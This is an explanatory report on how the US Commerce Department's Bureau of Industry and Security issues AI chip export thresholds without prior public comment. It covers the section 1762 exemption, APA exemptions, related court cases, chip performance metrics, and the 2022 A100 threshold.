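# National security exemptions from public comment in US export rules for AI chips

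## How AI chip exports are controlled and how US agencies normally make rules

The United States restricts foreign sales of advanced AI chips through regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. A chip whose computing performance reaches a set threshold needs a government licence before anyone may ship it to certain countries, while a slower chip may need none. Most US agencies must publish a threshold like this as a proposal, let the public comment and answer the comments before making it law. BIS does not have to do this when it controls exports, because Congress exempted it in 2018. Affected companies therefore tend to first see a threshold when it is already law, or a few days before.

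A recent example is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargo. According to a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS put the rule on public display on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Its central threshold is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. The public can submit comments arguing for a different threshold until 19 January 2027, but the 12 million figure is binding in the meantime.

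### Who controls chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets its controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover purely civilian goods, goods with both civilian and military uses, and some military goods that do not warrant the stricter arms-export rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). AI chips fall in the second group, usually called dual-use goods, because the same processor can train a chatbot or run a simulation for a weapons designer.

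An exporter first finds the product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on a published list. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created this code in October 2022, along with 4A090 for computers that contain such chips. It put some less powerful chips under an older code, 3A991, which carries a much lighter anti-terrorism control aimed at a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. The exporter then checks whether the destination requires a licence, whether an exception applies, and whether the buyer or intended use is restricted separately. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods that others can buy without one. Some controls extend to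 products made abroad with US technology, which is important for chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Secretary uses the main export control powers in consultation with the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. Under a neighbouring section, the President is to rely on these officials and the Director of National Intelligence. For individual sales, the licensing part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows Defense, Energy and State to review any application, but BIS is to decide applications without referring them to other agencies where it can.

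It is harder to tell how much say the other departments have in practice. In *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, Lotz (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting US chips to China. Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had favoured putting the company on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen", suggesting that Commerce could hold up a decision the others wanted. Two days later, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that described the new data centre rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A chip company that wants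 to influence a threshold before publication may therefore not know which department to approach.

### How BIS reviews a licence application

A licence requirement allows exports that officials approve. How restrictive it is depends on the review policy, which sets officials' starting position on an application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they have a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption and weigh the facts of each sale.

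The same chip can fall under any of these review policies, depending on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for applications to ship advanced chips to China and other countries in the EAR's Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list. It set a presumption of approval for other destinations that required a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. It also added case-by-case review for certain items. The 2022 rule had already used case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China whose owners were American or from listed partner countries. Officials were to consider the level of the technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans.

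The policy for reviewing licence applications affects whether companies apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China. BIS predicted 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the expected result. The figure comes from a paperwork estimate and is not a sales forecast, but with it BIS acknowledges that a presumption of denial deters some applications. The H200 needed a licence both before and after the change. An agency can therefore open or close a market without changing the licence requirement or the thresholds that trigger it.

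### Notice and comment, step by step

Federal agencies ordinarily make regulations through a process called notice and comment, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. To see what each step does, suppose an agency that had to follow this process wanted to set a performance threshold for chips.

The agency first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must identify the agency's legal authority and give either the text of the rule or a description of the issues. Chipmakers and their customers can then see a proposed threshold while the agency can still change it. Courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which prevents an agency from proposing one rule and adopting a very different one. If the agency proposes a limit on chips and then finalises a limit on cloud computing, it probably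 has to publish a new proposal.

The agency is also expected to show the basis for the number. The classic case is *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which a federal appeals court faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for basing emission limits on test data that cement makers had not been able to examine in time. Some judges doubt that the APA's text requires this much, but agencies generally comply. For our threshold, the basis might be an estimate of how much computing a particular military application needs. Without that estimate, an engineer can object that the threshold will hurt sales but can't judge whether it is set correctly.

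Then anyone may comment, including foreign companies and private citizens. The APA sets no minimum comment period, but 30 to 60 days is common. The purpose is to gather facts that the agency lacks, so one letter that points out an error in a formula may carry more weight than a thousand identical letters. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed that asking for public comments before imposing controls "can reduce unintended consequences", but maintained that it must sometimes act too fast to do so.

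The agency must then respond to the comments. The APA requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but courts read this to require an answer to every significant comment. The agency may reject a commenter's better-sounding threshold, but it must explain why in writing, and the explanation becomes part of the record available to later officials, Congress and judges.

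A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, so that companies have time to classify their products, retrain staff and rewrite contracts. But BIS argued in 2023 that a six-month delay for its 2022 export controls would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile the equipment it meant to deny them. That seems right for six months, but the argument is weaker against a 30-day delay, which BIS gave most of the 2023 rule.

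Finally, someone harmed by the rule can sue. A court may set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that do not fit the evidence. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's withdrawal of a car safety requirement because the regulators had not considered requiring airbags alone. Judges assess whether the explanation the agency gave when it acted is sound, but they do not choose the rule's terms themselves. The earlier steps would be much weaker without court review, because an agency that no court can review loses little by answering its critics badly. The 2018 exemption lifts both the APA's rulemaking requirements and its judicial review requirements.

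### Final rules, interim final rules and guidance

A *final rule* is binding law that the agency regards as finished. A proposal and a round of comments normally come first, but not always. The January 2026 rule on the H200 was a final rule that took effect on the day of publication and invited no comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), issued in November 2026, was also a final rule. It kept an earlier rule on subsidiaries of listed companies on hold until 10 January 2027.

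An *interim final rule* is also binding law. The agency puts it into force without first proposing it, usually asks for comments afterwards, and may amend it in response. Other agencies typically have to show "good cause" for skipping the proposal, such as an emergency, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can rely on its exemption. Most of the AI chip rules have taken this form, including BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

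BIS received substantive comments on its October 2022 interim final rule, but answered them only after the controls had been in force for about a year. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents US chip companies, filed its comments on 13 January 2023, after BIS had extended the deadline. BIS counted 43 responsive comments on 78 topics and published its answers in October 2023 as part of two further interim final rules. By then, any company that had correctly identified a mistake in the rule had already had to operate under it.

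When an agency issues an interim final rule, it can delay the compliance date so that companies have a chance to object before they must comply. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, was issued as an interim final rule, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May 2025 as both the start date for most of its requirements and the deadline for comments.

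*Guidance* is a statement of how an agency reads its rules or intends to use them. It does not change the regulation, but companies rely on it in their business. The law firm Wiley describes an example in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014 and did not narrow it until the November 2026 rule. Guidance can also make a regulation ineffective without repealing it. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not formally rescind it until a year and a half later. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in the meantime which parts of the rule still applied, because some of them had codified older BIS guidance.

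### How the rules measure a chip

In October 2023 BIS rewrote the entry for 3A090 to simplify the calculations, and the two measures that matter most date from then. The first is *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a raw operation count would depend heavily on which number format the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying by the bit length largely cancels this difference.

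Nvidia's H100, a data centre chip from 2022, illustrates how TPP is calculated. Nvidia advertises about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the fastest version, called SXM. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. TPP uses the "dense" rate, without the shortcut, which is half as high at about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives 15,824, or a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, the dense rate is about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same answer. The H100 on a standard plug-in card is slower and has a TPP nearer 12,100, so the product name alone does not determine a chip's TPP.

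The second measure, *performance density*, is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. The die is the piece of silicon holding the circuits, and the applicable area counts only logic circuits made with relatively modern transistors. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or roughly 19.4. A small chip can have a modest TPP and a high performance density. A density threshold therefore covers weaker chips that a buyer could use in large numbers in place of a stronger one.

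### The main chip rules, 2022 to 2026

| Rule | Type | Effective date | Comment window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Export Controls | Interim final | 7, 12 and 21 October 2022, in stages | To 12 December 2022, later extended |
| Implementation of Additional Export Controls | Interim final | 17 November 2023 | To 18 December 2023 |
| Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions | Interim final | 2 December 2024 | To 14 March 2025, as extended |
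| Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion | Interim final | 13 January 2025; most compliance due from 15 May 2025 | To 15 May 2025 |
| Additional Due Diligence Measures | Interim final | 16 January 2025 | To 14 March 2025 |
| Revision to License Review Policy | Final | 15 January 2026 | None |
| Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors | Interim final | 19 November 2026 | To 19 January 2027 |

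The table leaves out the separate 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment, general changes to the Entity List, and rules that mainly correct earlier ones. It also leaves out controls that BIS imposed by private letter, which have no comment window because BIS does not publish them as rules.

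## The laws that let the Commerce Department skip public comment

An agency needs legal authority to issue a binding rule without first proposing it, and BIS can use any of three exemptions. Two are in the APA and are available to any agency, one for military and foreign affairs functions and one for "good cause". The third is for export controls and is in section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law that gives BIS most of its powers.

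In its January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited only section 1762 for skipping public comment, not the foreign affairs exemption, even though the chip controls mostly target China. BIS can use section 1762 without showing that a rule is urgent, sensitive or even important.

### The foreign affairs exemption

Under 5 U.S.C. 553(a)(1), the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) do not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". For an exempt rule, an agency can skip the published proposal, the public comment period and the usual 30-day wait before the rule takes effect. The agency does not have to make a written finding to use the exemption, but if someone sues, it has to convince a judge that the exemption covers the rule.

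Almost any trade or immigration rule affects foreigners in some way, so a loose reading of the APA's foreign affairs exemption would cover a great deal. The congressional committees behind the APA warned in their reports that the exemption should not cover every function that extends beyond the country's borders. They gave the example of a function that should be exempt because it is so bound up with foreign relations that public rulemaking would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences". Several courts have since turned that example into a test.

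The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, used the test in *Yassini v. Crosland* (1980). During the Iran hostage crisis, immigration officials had skipped notice and comment when they withdrew permission for some Iranians to stay in the United States. The court accepted this because the decision was part of the President's response to the crisis, but it warned that the exemption would be far too broad if it covered immigration rules in general.

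In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit in New York upheld a programme, begun after the September 11 attacks, that made men from certain mostly Muslim countries register with the government. The judges said a comment process might reveal intelligence by making officials explain why they considered a country's citizens a threat, and that a public debate about it could damage relations with that country. Comments would also have slowed down an effort to collect information quickly.

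Not every court requires proof of such consequences. In *City of New York v. Permanent Mission of India* (2010), the Second Circuit held that the government does not need it when a rule concerns diplomacy itself, as the rule on taxing diplomats' housing did. In *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. Trump* (2020), the federal district court in Washington, D.C. asked whether an asylum rule "clearly and directly" involved the conduct of international relations. The government argued that the rule would help it negotiate with Mexico and other countries, but the judge held that this was not enough.

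The harm from public comment on chip controls might differ from one part of a rule to the next. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold there could end up with forbidden buyers. It also said it would consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. A public debate about which governments belong on that list could plausibly do the kind of harm that the Second Circuit described. A debate about whether the data centre threshold should be 12 million or 10 million TPP seems much less likely to hurt foreign relations more than the rule itself does.

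### The good cause exception

The APA also lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must include this finding and brief reasons for it in the rule. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal rules, reads the exception narrowly. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), it refused to defer to the FCC's view of whether it had good cause.

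Comment is "unnecessary" when a rule is routine and has little effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this ground for *Updated Statements of Legal Authority for the Export Administration Regulations*, which only updated legal citations and changed nobody's rights or obligations. Comment is "impracticable" when an agency cannot consult the public and still do its job in time. The D.C. Circuit accepted an argument of this kind in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), which concerned rules for revoking the certificates of pilots whom security officials considered a threat. Comment is "contrary to the public interest" when announcing a rule in advance would cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The standard example is a price freeze, because sellers who hear about it in advance will raise their prices before it starts.

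Agencies often lose these cases. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had issued an interim final rule that let one engine maker, Navistar, pay penalties instead of meeting an emissions standard. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down because the only emergency was Navistar's, and Navistar had caused it by betting on a different technology. The Second Circuit added in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NHTSA* (2018) that an agency cannot create good cause through its own delay.

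BIS could probably make a decent good cause argument for some chip controls. Its 2023 claim that Chinese buyers would use a delay to stockpile equipment is essentially the price freeze argument. The H200 rule would have been harder to defend on this ground. It relaxed a control, so Chinese buyers had nothing to gain by rushing to buy before it took effect, and President Trump had announced the policy the month before. BIS would have needed another reason, perhaps that delay would cost American companies sales or complicate trade talks, and a court might well have rejected it.

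### The section 1762 exemption

The third exemption is in section 1762 of ECRA, codified at *50 U.S.C. § 4821*. It exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, which contain the APA's rules on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. Two exceptions preserve hearings for people facing penalties. The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so the public can still request BIS records, although another part of ECRA keeps licensing information confidential.

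This wording exempts any rule that BIS issues under ECRA's export control provisions, whatever the rule does. BIS does not have to show that the rule was urgent, that comments would reveal secrets or that another government would object, and it does not have to explain why it chose not to consult.

| | Foreign affairs exemption | Good cause exception | Section 1762 exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any agency | Any agency | Agencies exercising ECRA export control functions |
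| What the agency must justify | That the rule involves a military or foreign affairs function | That comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest | Only that it is acting under ECRA |
| Written finding in the rule | Not required | Required, with brief reasons | Not required |
| APA court review | Remains | Remains | Removed |

The H200 rule shows how little BIS has to write to skip public comment. In discussing its legal authority, BIS stated that section 1762(a) allowed it to issue the changes as a final rule without prior notice and comment. Under "Rulemaking Requirements", it repeated that section 1762 exempted the rule from the requirements for a proposed rule, public participation and a delayed effective date. BIS gave policy reasons for allowing more sales, but no reason for deciding without comments.

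BIS uses the same wording for minor changes. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave chip designers more time to apply for approved status, moving the deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Factories can more easily ship chips for approved designers because they can then overcome a presumption that an advanced chip needs a licence. The rule took effect on 7 April, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register.

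Under section 1762, BIS did not have to show good cause for skipping public comment. Without that exemption, it might have claimed good cause because the old deadline was less than a week away and the change helped the companies concerned. A critic could have answered that BIS had set the deadline itself and had known about it for more than a year.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again cited section 1762(a) when it extended the suspension of its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. That suspension began as part of a trade truce with China, so BIS would also have had a good case for the foreign affairs exemption. BIS has sometimes cited both, as it did in its first rule on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, where it relied on section 1762 and claimed the military or foreign affairs exemption as an independent ground. Citing both gives the agency a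 fallback, but the H200 rule suggests that BIS now considers section 1762 sufficient by itself.

### The public participation clause of 1979

Export controls have been exempt from most of the APA for nearly as long as the APA has existed. Congress included an exemption in the Export Control Act of 1949 and kept it in the Export Administration Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-72* (1979). Section 13(a) of the 1979 Act excluded the same APA sections that section 1762(a) excludes today.

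But Section 13(b) of the 1979 Act stated Congress's intent that the agency should, "to the extent practicable", publish regulations imposing export controls in proposed form and give the public a meaningful opportunity to comment before they took effect. If a control had to take effect immediately, Congress wanted the agency to invite comments anyway, consider them fully and then reissue the regulation in final form.

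Section 14(a)(20) also required the Commerce Secretary to explain, in an annual report to Congress, each case in which the department had skipped public comment by not first issuing a regulation in proposed form.

The clause was in the Act from the beginning. Congress amended section 13 in 1985 and 1988, but the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* show that it did not change the clause. The amendments mostly concerned individual cases. In 1985 Congress gave people facing civil penalties a hearing before an administrative law judge, and in 1988 it let them appeal some decisions to the D.C. Circuit.

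Congress asked for more consultation elsewhere in the Act. Its *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* required the Secretary to meet regularly with businesses, labour organisations and interested citizens. The Secretary also had to review the list of controlled goods at least once a year, announce the review in the Federal Register, let affected parties submit comments and data, and publish the reasons for any changes. A computer maker that had missed its chance to object to a threshold could have submitted new evidence the following year.

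The 1985 Act also addressed a problem familiar from AI chips, where a fixed performance threshold covers more and more ordinary products as chips improve. It allowed the Secretary to provide for annual increases in the performance level at which a product needed a licence, so that controls would lift as the technology became obsolete. One criterion for removing a product was the anticipated needs of the military in the countries subject to the controls. The Act did not require automatic increases, but it did require a yearly review at which companies could request an increase.

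The 1979 Act expired on 20 August 2001. *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003) describes how the President kept the export regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a general law for dealing with foreign threats. During those years BIS routinely cited the APA's foreign affairs exemption when it skipped comment, which is probably why people still associate export controls with that exemption.

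In 2018 Congress again gave export controls a permanent statute and restored a specific exemption, but left out the public participation clause. The exemption is the first of three subsections in Section 1762. The second covers administrative law judges, and the third requires notifying two congressional committees before amending the regulations. None of the three mentions proposed rules or public comment.

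This omission has limited importance. The old clause expressed an intent and applied only where practicable, and the same section removed judicial review under the APA. A company that thought the department should have consulted it would have had little chance of enforcing the clause in court. The clause also covered only regulations "imposing controls", so a rule that relaxed a control, like the H200 rule, would arguably have fallen outside it.

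Still, the clause set a default. If it applied today, BIS would have to explain why proposing the October 2022 controls was impracticable, and it would be expected to issue a final rule instead of more interim ones. Under ECRA, BIS can decide whether to invite comments even after issuing a rule, and it chose not to for the H200 rule.

### Emerging technologies under section 1758

ECRA does require public comment in one place, Section 1758. That section requires the President to set up a continuing process, involving several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls might affect research in the United States, and whether controls would stop the technology from spreading. The process must also "include a notice and comment period". Because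 this requirement comes from ECRA itself, the exemption from the APA does not remove it.

In November 2018 BIS asked for public comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including artificial intelligence, microprocessors, advanced computing, quantum technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). It did so in an advance notice, which agencies use to gather information before they have a proposal. The notice contained no performance thresholds. In May 2022 BIS published a proposed rule on four marine toxins that it had identified under section 1758, so that the public could comment on specific controls before they took effect.

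BIS based its recent chip rules on sections 1753 and 1754, which it cited in both the H200 rule and the April 2026 deadline extension, although AI chips might seem obvious candidates for section 1758. Section 1753 authorises controls on exports, on re-exports from one foreign country to another, and on transfers within a country. Section 1754 lets BIS keep a list of controlled items, require licences and take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, as long as no other law prohibits it. These powers are broad enough to support a chip threshold, and BIS can use them without triggering the comment requirement.

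BIS can also argue from the statute's text that section 1758 does not cover these chips. The section covers only technologies that are not already "critical technologies" under certain parts of the law on foreign investment in American companies, and those parts include items that BIS controls for regional stability. BIS controls advanced AI chips for that reason, and in January 2026 it changed the H200 policy by amending the regional stability section of its regulations. On this reading, once BIS has used its general powers to put a chip on the control list, it can keep changing the threshold without going through the section 1758 process.

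The counterargument is that BIS could then avoid the comment requirement for any new technology by listing it under sections 1753 and 1754 first, which would make the requirement nearly optional. Congress presumably meant the requirement to have some effect. But Congress attached it to the identification of technologies, and section 1758 does not require BIS to identify a technology there before using its other powers. Section 1758 also allows interim controls, including by telling an individual company that it needs a licence, so even a technology that goes through the identification process could be subject to a binding threshold that the public has not yet seen.

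BIS's interim final rule of September 2024 is a good example of how it handles new technologies. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule covered quantum computers and their components, tools for making advanced semiconductors, additive manufacturing for metal parts, and gate-all-around, a transistor design for high-performance chips. The controls applied worldwide, with an exception for countries that had adopted equivalent ones.

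Most of the rule took effect on 6 September 2024, and comments were due by 5 November. For quantum exports to certain destinations, companies did not have to comply until the comment deadline, so that they had time to apply for licences and revise their procedures. The AI Diffusion Rule likewise had a single date for both compliance and comments.

Engineers might have had comments on the rule's technical details. For quantum computers, the lowest tier started at 34 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, combined with a very low error rate. BIS had asked the public about quantum technology in general in its 2018 notice, but companies could not comment usefully on the 34-qubit threshold because nobody had proposed it yet. However, BIS had a reason to act quickly, because it was aligning its controls with those of other governments and a long American comment period would have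 left a gap between them.

### The State Department's 2025 determination

The State Department tried to widen the foreign affairs exemption for the whole government in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), signed on 21 February and published on 14 March 2025. In the notice, Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that all efforts by any federal agency to control "the transfer of goods, services, data, technology, and other items across the borders" are a foreign affairs function under the APA. The determination also covers the entry and exit of people. Most of the notice is about border security and immigration, but it lists export control enforcement among the relevant policies.

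The State Department had long claimed the exemption for its own work. Its determination now extends the reasoning to every agency involved in border security, immigration and trade, according to *DOS Determines Immigration APA Foreign Affairs Function*, a page from NAFSA, an association of international educators. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* (2025) describes the determination as part of a longer trend of agencies claiming the exemption more often.

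In *"Foreign Affairs" Assertion May Impact Public Comment, Timing for U.S. Trade Rules* (2025), the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent expected the determination to help agencies issue customs and trade regulations without prior comment. In a copy of the article on the legal news site Mondaq, the firm wrote that comments on proposed trade rules have often led agencies to adjust standards, correct errors and clear up ambiguities, and that these improvements could be lost.

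The determination probably does not settle the matter in court. Judges decide for themselves what the APA means, and the Supreme Court reinforced this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The Secretary's wording is also hard to reconcile with the older cases. In *Yassini*, the Ninth Circuit applied the exemption to one decision made during a crisis but refused to extend it to immigration rules generally. The determination covers "all efforts" without requiring evidence that public comment would harm relations with any country. A court that applies the "definitely undesirable international consequences" test would presumably still ask the government to identify those consequences.

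The determination changes little for BIS's chip rules for now, because section 1762 already exempts them. It could matter more where BIS uses other statutes. In January 2024, for example, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It based the proposal on emergency powers outside ECRA, so section 1762 did not apply, and it asked for comments first. Under the 2025 determination, the department could argue that a similar rule would not need a comment period because it would control access to technology across borders.

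The determination also gives BIS a second legal basis for skipping public comment. If Congress repealed the section 1762 exemption, BIS could claim the foreign affairs exemption for the same chip rules. Repeal would therefore not guarantee a comment period, though BIS would have to defend its claim before a judge, which it does not have to do now.

### No small-business analysis

Skipping the proposal also removes the analysis required by the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. When an agency proposes a rule, the Act requires it to estimate how many small businesses, small non-profit organisations and small local governments the rule would affect, describe what they would have to do to comply, and discuss alternatives that would cost them less. The agency publishes this analysis for comment and revises it for the final rule. It can avoid the full analysis by certifying, with a factual basis,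 that the rule will not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of these small entities.

These requirements apply only when the APA or another law requires a notice of proposed rulemaking. Section 1762 removes the notice requirement, so BIS does not have to prepare the analysis or certify that small businesses will be unaffected. In both the H200 rule and the April 2026 extension, BIS stated that the Act's requirements did not apply and that it had prepared no analysis.

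This probably matters less for the H200 rule than for others. BIS's example chips come from Nvidia and AMD, which are not small businesses, though smaller exporters and the independent laboratories that must test shipments may also bear some of the work. A new company, however, can design a chip and pay a factory to make it. BIS predicted that the April extension would lead to 20 more approved designers and 385 more hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each. It did not say how many of the 20 were likely to be small, or whether a simpler application would be enough for those companies.

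A different law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, still applies and requires the estimate of those hours, which cover the time people spend on government forms and records. Paperwork is a small part of an export rule's cost, and the estimate excludes lost sales, product redesigns and customers who switch to foreign suppliers.

In its paperwork estimate for the H200 rule, BIS expected 100 extra licence applications a year, each taking 29.7 minutes. That comes to 49.5 hours, but BIS put the total increase at 28.3 hours and did not explain the difference. The 21-hour gap is unimportant, but it is the sort of mistake that someone usually points out during a comment period.

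## Rules that took effect before comment: the 2022 to 2024 chip thresholds

BIS set its main chip thresholds between 2022 and 2024 through interim final rules, so each one took effect before the public could comment on it. BIS replaced the October 2022 threshold after a year, partly because commenters found the measurement ambiguous and partly because chips just outside the threshold turned out to be nearly as useful as the chips it covered.

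### From draft to binding rule

BIS drafts an interim final rule on chips and settles the text with officials from other departments, who may rely on intelligence that BIS cannot publish. Its Technical Advisory Committees, made up largely of industry specialists, also advise it on the technical limits in the control list and sometimes meet in closed session. BIS later told commenters that it had consulted these committees before issuing the October 2022 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). A company with an engineer on a committee may therefore have had some influence on the rule, while everyone else had to wait for the published text.

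The White House may also review a draft. Under Executive Order 12866, agencies send "significant" rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) with an assessment of their costs and benefits. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its rule was not significant because it pertained to a military or foreign affairs function. The order excludes such rules unless they involve "the import or export of non-defense articles and services", and most buyers of AI chips are civilian. BIS did not discuss that limit. It treated the October 2023 rule as significant, but the Federal Register's online record lists the December 2024 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) as not significant.

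Once the departments agree, the Office of the Federal Register puts the rule on public display, usually a few days before printing it. A rule can take effect before it is printed. BIS released the October 2022 rule on 7 October, and it appeared in the Federal Register on 13 October. By then, the controls on chipmaking equipment had been in force for six days. The chip threshold took effect on 21 October. BIS held an hour-long public briefing on the first day and later posted answers to common questions. One commenter complained that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on the rule.

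Because the rules took effect with so little warning, BIS let shipments that were on a dock or in transit on 7 October continue under the old rules if they were exported by 7 November. It also issued a temporary general licence, valid until April 2023, so that many foreign companies could keep assembling and testing chips in China for customers elsewhere. Companies normally use a comment period to tell an agency which exceptions they need. Without comments beforehand, BIS had to guess, and it then asked for comments on whether the licence should last longer.

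Comments go into a public docket, although a company can file a confidential version alongside a public one. BIS then decides whether to amend the rule, answer the comments or do neither. ECRA sets no deadline for any of this.

### The October 2022 threshold

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip under 3A090 if it met both parts of a test:

- its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more; and
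- it could exchange data with other chips, not counting volatile memory, at a combined rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more in both directions.

The transfer rate mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly share intermediate results. A fast chip with slow connections spends part of its time waiting for data. Requiring both conditions let BIS avoid restricting fast chips that seemed less suited to large clusters, such as those in gaming computers.

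The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave fairly detailed reasons for controlling advanced chips in general. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and decisions, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited the use of advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to surveil Chinese citizens. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell which buyers were harmless.

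BIS did not explain why it chose 4,800 and 600, and the numbers appear only in the control list entry, not in its explanation of the rule. It did not estimate how much computing any of the military uses required, say which existing chips it meant to cover, or compare the threshold with a higher or lower one. It invited comments on whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted, but gave commenters no reasoning for the threshold that they could evaluate.

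BIS said it would not use section 1758 of ECRA, which covers emerging technologies, for the chipmaking equipment in the same rule because the need to counter China's actions was urgent and a section 1758 rule would include notice and comment. It claimed the section 1762 exemption for the rule as a whole and, independently, the foreign affairs exemption.

### The A100 and the A800

BIS seems to have set the thresholds so that Nvidia's A100, a data centre chip from 2020, would just meet them. The A100 performs about 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold. Its NVLink connection to other Nvidia chips carries exactly 600 GB/s. BIS had already required a licence for the A100 by private letter in August 2022, before it wrote the general test.

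That is a reasonable way to choose a threshold if the A100 is the weakest chip that worries the government. Nvidia could also see from it exactly what to change. By early November 2022, about a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power as the A100 but an NVLink rate of 400 GB/s. The rule covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher rate, so Nvidia had to make sure that buyers could not restore that rate, and it said publicly that they could not. Nvidia later sold China a similar version of the more powerful H100, the H800, with a 400 GB/s connection and most of the H100's computing power for AI.

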